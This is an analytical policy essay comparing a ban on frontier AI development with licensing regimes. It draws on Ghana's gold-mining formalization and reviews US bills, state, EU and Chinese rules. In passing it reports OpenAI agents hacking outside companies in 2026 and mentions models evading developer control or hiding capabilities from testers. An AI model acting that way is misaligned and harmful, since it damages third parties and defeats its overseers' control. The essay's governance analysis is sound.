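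Formalization may even increase the total amount of mining by making it safer, more profitable and easier to finance. It can also spread better equipment. GHEITI reports that the government, with Chinese sponsorship, once sent small-scale miners to China to learn more efficient methods. They came back with Chanfang engines for crushing and milling ore, and other miners later put these engines into river dredges. The programme was meant to improve legal mining, but it helped introduce the machines that Ghana's soldiers now burn by the hundred.

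### The case for funding it properly

Hilson and Maconachie would object that Ghana has never given formalization a fair trial. In their account, successive governments spent money on collecting the miners' gold but had little interest in the miners. By the mid-2000s the state agency had 700 licensed buyers travelling to the mines, but there were only about 100 licensed operations. In 1999 the International Labour Organization had urged countries to simplify registration, but Ghana later made it more expensive. Hilson and Maconachie blame this bureaucracy for much of the environmental damage, because it keeps miners in an informal economy where nobody supervises or trains them.

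The backlog of applications supports them, since thousands of people had done what the law required and were waiting for a minister's decision. Cheaper licences, geological surveys and decisions by district offices would almost certainly raise the share of miners with licences. GHEITI recommends looking at Tanzania and Ethiopia for ways to decentralize licensing decisions.

This is less certain to reduce the damage. The 1990s programme was the closest Ghana has come to what Hilson and Maconachie want. It provided money for testing equipment, spreading new techniques and mapping deposits, and small-scale mining grew rapidly during and after it. They could fairly reply that mining kept growing after the support stopped. A licence would limit harm only if inspectors visited often enough to enforce its conditions and the government capped the number of plots or the area miners could clear.

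Formalizing today's miners would be affordable. The World Bank project behind the 1990s reforms cost $12.3 million, or at most $410 for each of the 30,000 miners working then, since some of the money went to other purposes. Spending the same amount per miner on a million miners today would come to $410 million, about 3.5% of what small-scale gold exports earned between January and 20 October 2026. But the government could not simply raise this money from exporters, because a 3.5% levy would be higher than the tax that drove the trade to Dubai.

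## Licensing AI developers compared with a ban

Licensing frontier AI development would still ban it for anyone without a licence, so a government would have to look for undeclared data centres and untracked chips as well as supervise the licensed companies. In return, it would learn more about those companies' work, and fewer developers would have a reason to hide. But a licence can keep AI below a capability ceiling only if it limits what companies build and use internally, and most existing rules and bills focus on what they release.

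### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US federal bills to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

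| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block it | Government can block dangerous models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Pace of development | No direct limit | Regulator can require limits | No direct limit |

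Only the MONITOR Act creates a full licensing system, and it requires a licence to release a model, not to build one. The difference between requiring approval and having a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow, because a model that needs approval stays unreleased until officials act, while one they can only block can be released unless they act in time. The FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards for deciding when to do so.

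### Who needs a licence

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. Developers entered higher tiers based on how much they and their affiliates had spent on AI over three years (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One supporter said that tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller innovators red tape (quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

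Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below this threshold, though training even one model above it would still have made Anthropic a frontier developer. A licensing law with a fixed threshold would therefore go out of date in the same way as a ban.

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws. A revenue test is a reasonable way to decide who can afford the paperwork, but it would miss a secret project with no revenue and might miss a start-up with a billion dollars from investors. A law meant to enforce a ceiling needs to cover developers based on what they are building.

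### What the regulator sees and who does the testing

An applicant could submit a finished model, a plan for a training run, or both. A plan gives officials a chance to refuse before the model exists, which is why the Sanders-Casar bill requires one. The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents and to explain, in safety frameworks, how they will manage serious risks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

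The definition of an incident affects how early the regulator hears of a problem. FPF notes that the Great American AI Act, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. Companies would therefore have had to report some near misses, and those reports are the most useful to a regulator trying to prevent a disaster.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally or released them. The other two bills leave testing to private organisations. The Great American AI Act also relied on private auditors, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Government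 evaluators would see the same secrets, so the objection applies to almost any serious test.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing, because there are only about five frontier labs. Private testing would require a new industry of assessors. If the labs pay them, an assessor who fails a model may lose next year's contract, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result.

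Government testers would need enough money and staff. The institute warns that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. IFP recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year, an amount Anthropic earned in about 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. That budget would also have to cover CAISI's other work.

### Conditions and withdrawal

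The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research.

A growth limit could mean anything from a slight delay to a complete stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on a common scale of capability. With a cap of 0.2 points a year, the same gain would take almost three years. A cap of zero would be a moratorium for the licensed companies. The regulator could change the cap without a new law. Whether that is an advantage over a fixed ban or a weakness depends on how careful the regulator is. Since capability tests are easy to manipulate, a limit on inputs such as research compute would probably be easier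 to check.

A regulator also has to be able to withdraw approval. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models. Companies would be able to challenge a blocking order in federal court, which would protect them from arbitrary decisions. But if a judge suspended the order while the case continued, the company could release the model, and nobody could recall any weights it had published.

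Withdrawing approval for an AI model also achieves less than taking back a miner's plot, because the company can keep the model and use it for research unless the order covers internal use. The same is true of a model that was never approved.

The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifteenth in that time. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect AI systems able to train their own successors as early as summer 2027. The Act's limits on growth could therefore take effect after the developments they were meant to slow. The emergency powers would cover part of the gap, but Jacobs describes them as a way to stop models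 that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Officials might be unable to prove that a model posed an immediate danger, even if it were far above a chosen ceiling.

### Approval and registration so far

The United States already has an informal approval process. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's suspension of two models and OpenAI's delay of another showed that the government has had more power in practice than a voluntary process would give it. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

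Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is too early to judge the audits. A president could abandon these arrangements without a vote in Congress, so they are a poor basis for a limit that has to last for years.

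State laws require less than licensing would. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has opened registration for large developers before its law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. A registered developer does not need permission to train its next model. These laws could still help a future licensing system, because a regulator would already have a list of companies and some experience with their reports.

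Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which limits how far it can control what companies build.

China, which has the most experience of registration, requires providers to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, or about 20 a month. A government can therefore process far more AI applications than frontier licensing would produce. But the rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so registration gives officials much less control over what laboratories build than over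 what people can use.

### Five points of comparison

A government could ban frontier development, license it, or ban it until a licensing system is ready.

| | Ban | Licence | Ban, then licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs policing | Everyone with enough chips | Everyone with enough chips, plus the terms of each licence | The same as a ban, then the same as a licence |
| Reasons to hide | Strong for any developer who wants to continue | Weaker for licensed companies, strong for those refused | Strong at first, but weaker for companies that expect a licence |
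| Information for the regulator | Chip records, inspections and whistleblowers | Plans, test results and incident reports as well | Less at first, then the same as a licence |
| Holding a ceiling | Works until better methods outgrow the threshold | Works only if it covers internal development and officials refuse applications | The same as a ban until the first licences |
| Company influence | Pressure to weaken or repeal one law | Pressure on every decision | Pressure over when and how development resumes |

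### Detection and the incentive to hide

Even if the five best-equipped developers all received licences, inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody used the rest of the world's AI compute, which is probably more than half the total, for an unlicensed frontier model. They would need the same chip registers, satellite images and whistleblowers as under a ban. Foreign developers would also be just as hard to control, because US licensing rules would not bind a company in China.

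Inspection would be harder under licensing than under a ban. During a moratorium, any training run above the limit is a violation. Under licensing, inspectors would have to check whether officials had approved the run and whether it kept to the approved size and methods. Soldiers in Ghana faced a similar change when the blanket mining ban ended and they had to distinguish legal pits from illegal ones.

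A licence reduces the incentive to cheat by giving companies a lawful way to earn money. In the earlier example of a $1 billion gain and a $2.04 billion fine, a company with no lawful alternative profits on average from cheating if the chance of punishment is below 33%. If a licensed model would bring in $600 million, cheating adds only $400 million, and the threshold falls to 16%. If the company would also lose a licence worth $5 billion when punished, the threshold falls to about 5%.

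These figures are invented, but the effect should hold for any company with a good chance of a licence. Licensed companies would also have a commercial reason to report unlicensed rivals. A developer whose application fails has much less reason to obey, though competition from licensed models would reduce what it could earn by operating in secret.

### What licensing would tell the government

A regulator that reviews plans and tests models every few months should notice new methods sooner than one that mainly counts chips. It could then lower a compute threshold before many developers learned to get around it. METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that access to a company can be useful, but that the company can easily limit what others learn from it. A regulator could require full access as a condition of a licence.

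A government does not need a licensing system to collect this information. Another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how much of the research behind new AI systems is done by AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. A ban could include the same monitoring requirement, and inspectors would have to visit the companies anyway if people could still use existing models. The main advantage of licensing is that companies would have to cooperate to get something they wanted, whereas during a ban they might provide only what the law required.

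To find out what a new generation of models can do, the regulator would also have to let companies build them. Someone who thinks those models could cause a catastrophe will not accept that risk in exchange for better data.

### Can a licence hold a ceiling better than a ban?

Supporters of licensing can argue that a regulator with good information would notice when a ceiling was about to fail, while a ban would go out of date. This is plausible for the licensed companies, but only if the regulator controls development as well as release.

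If the law forbade the release of any model stronger than today's best, a company could still train a stronger one, keep it private and use thousands of copies to design its successor. The most capable systems would keep improving out of public view. IFP warns that faster automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, giving the company a great deal of economic power or an advantage in cyber operations. Anyone who stole the private model's weights would also have the stronger model.

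Unreleased models can also cause harm directly. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 ran on unreleased models, so a rule on public release would not have prevented the incident. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations cited such incidents in a letter to the Senate calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally (ARI, 2026).

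Even if a model is tested before internal use, it has already been trained. A better licence would require approval before a large training run, limit the compute and methods the company may use, and continue to apply during its later research. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth and inputs could support such a system, but the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release could not do so on its own, however strict the tests.

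The regulator must also be willing to refuse licences. Suppose that five companies each apply to train four models a year, and that for each model officials have a 5% chance of mistakenly approving one that turns out to exceed the ceiling. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 64%, or 18% if the error rate is 1%. A ban avoids these decisions. Both systems can fail through a secret training run or a threshold that is too high, but licensing adds the risk of a mistaken approval.

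Licensing would probably maintain a ceiling better than a ban whose threshold stayed the same for several years, provided that the licence covered internal work and the regulator kept lowering the limit. It would probably do worse than a ban with the same inspectors, the same access to companies and a threshold that also fell over time. Against that kind of ban, the case for licensing depends on its other advantages, especially that it gives developers less reason to hide their work.

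### Who influences the decisions

OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company can support regulation because it worries about the technology, because the rules would keep out competitors, or for both reasons. Companies can also influence the details of regulation. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers.

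Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

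A rule like this could stop an obviously dangerous model, but it could not enforce a ceiling, because officials would have to prove in every case that disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company then said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

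Companies and their investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed what the industry's donors spent on the 2026 midterms. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, believes that tech executives already write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he said, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

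Massie's prediction may be too pessimistic. All three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, which the industry has often opposed, and the SAFE AI Act goes well beyond Anthropic's draft. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans also said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

Companies could use political influence against a ban as well as a licensing system. Those that lost billions would lobby to repeal a ban, and a single success would end it nationwide. Under licensing, they could press for a higher limit, a friendlier evaluator or a faster decision, and outsiders would find these changes harder to notice than a repeal. In Ghana, the minister has to sign every mining licence, which favours applicants with political connections, and an AI licence would be worth far more than a ten-hectare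 gold mine.

The government has its own reasons to approve stronger models. Trump describes AI as a race, and the official in charge of the Super Intelligence Force also oversees intelligence agencies that could use the technology. An administration might demand early access to a model in return for a licence, or delay the application of a company that had criticised it. IFP advises against creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. Independent evaluators, published decisions and court appeals would reduce this risk, but each would slow the regulator.

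### When each option makes sense

The case for a ban is strongest if a single forbidden model could cause irreversible harm. Officials would not have to judge the safety of each new system with tests that can miss some of its capabilities. A ban would also be easier to explain to other countries. The United States and China could agree on a limit for training without first having to agree on how to evaluate models or trust each other's regulators to do it.

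Licensing is more attractive if most new models are safe and useful. Companies could develop medicines and better software while officials looked for models that were not, and the rules could tighten gradually as evidence of danger accumulated. Licensing is also easier to enact. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted by Newsweek, says it is uncertain whether the government has a legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause. Congress could create one, but the approval systems it is now considering already have sponsors, and one has support from both parties.

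If a ban were to lead to licensing, the government would use the pause to set up the regulator. In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI alongside safety standards, human oversight and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The Sanders-Casar bill would follow a broader pause with a review system. Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, companies could keep developing stronger models during most of the 18 months in which the government prepared its rules. A moratorium for those 18 months would prohibit that development and give companies hoping for a licence some reason to behave well.

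The weak point of this third option is the transition. Companies would want licences before the evaluators were ready, while some officials and campaigners might never accept that the evaluators were ready. If the law set a fixed end date, companies would gain from delaying the regulator's work. If it required a new vote to end the ban, they would have a reason to help the regulator, but a small group in Congress could keep the ban in force indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to end the ban only when the regulator had shown that it could inspect large training runs and find dangerous capabilities that testers had deliberately hidden in a model. The first licences could then allow small increases in capability, so that an early mistake by the regulator would be less dangerous.
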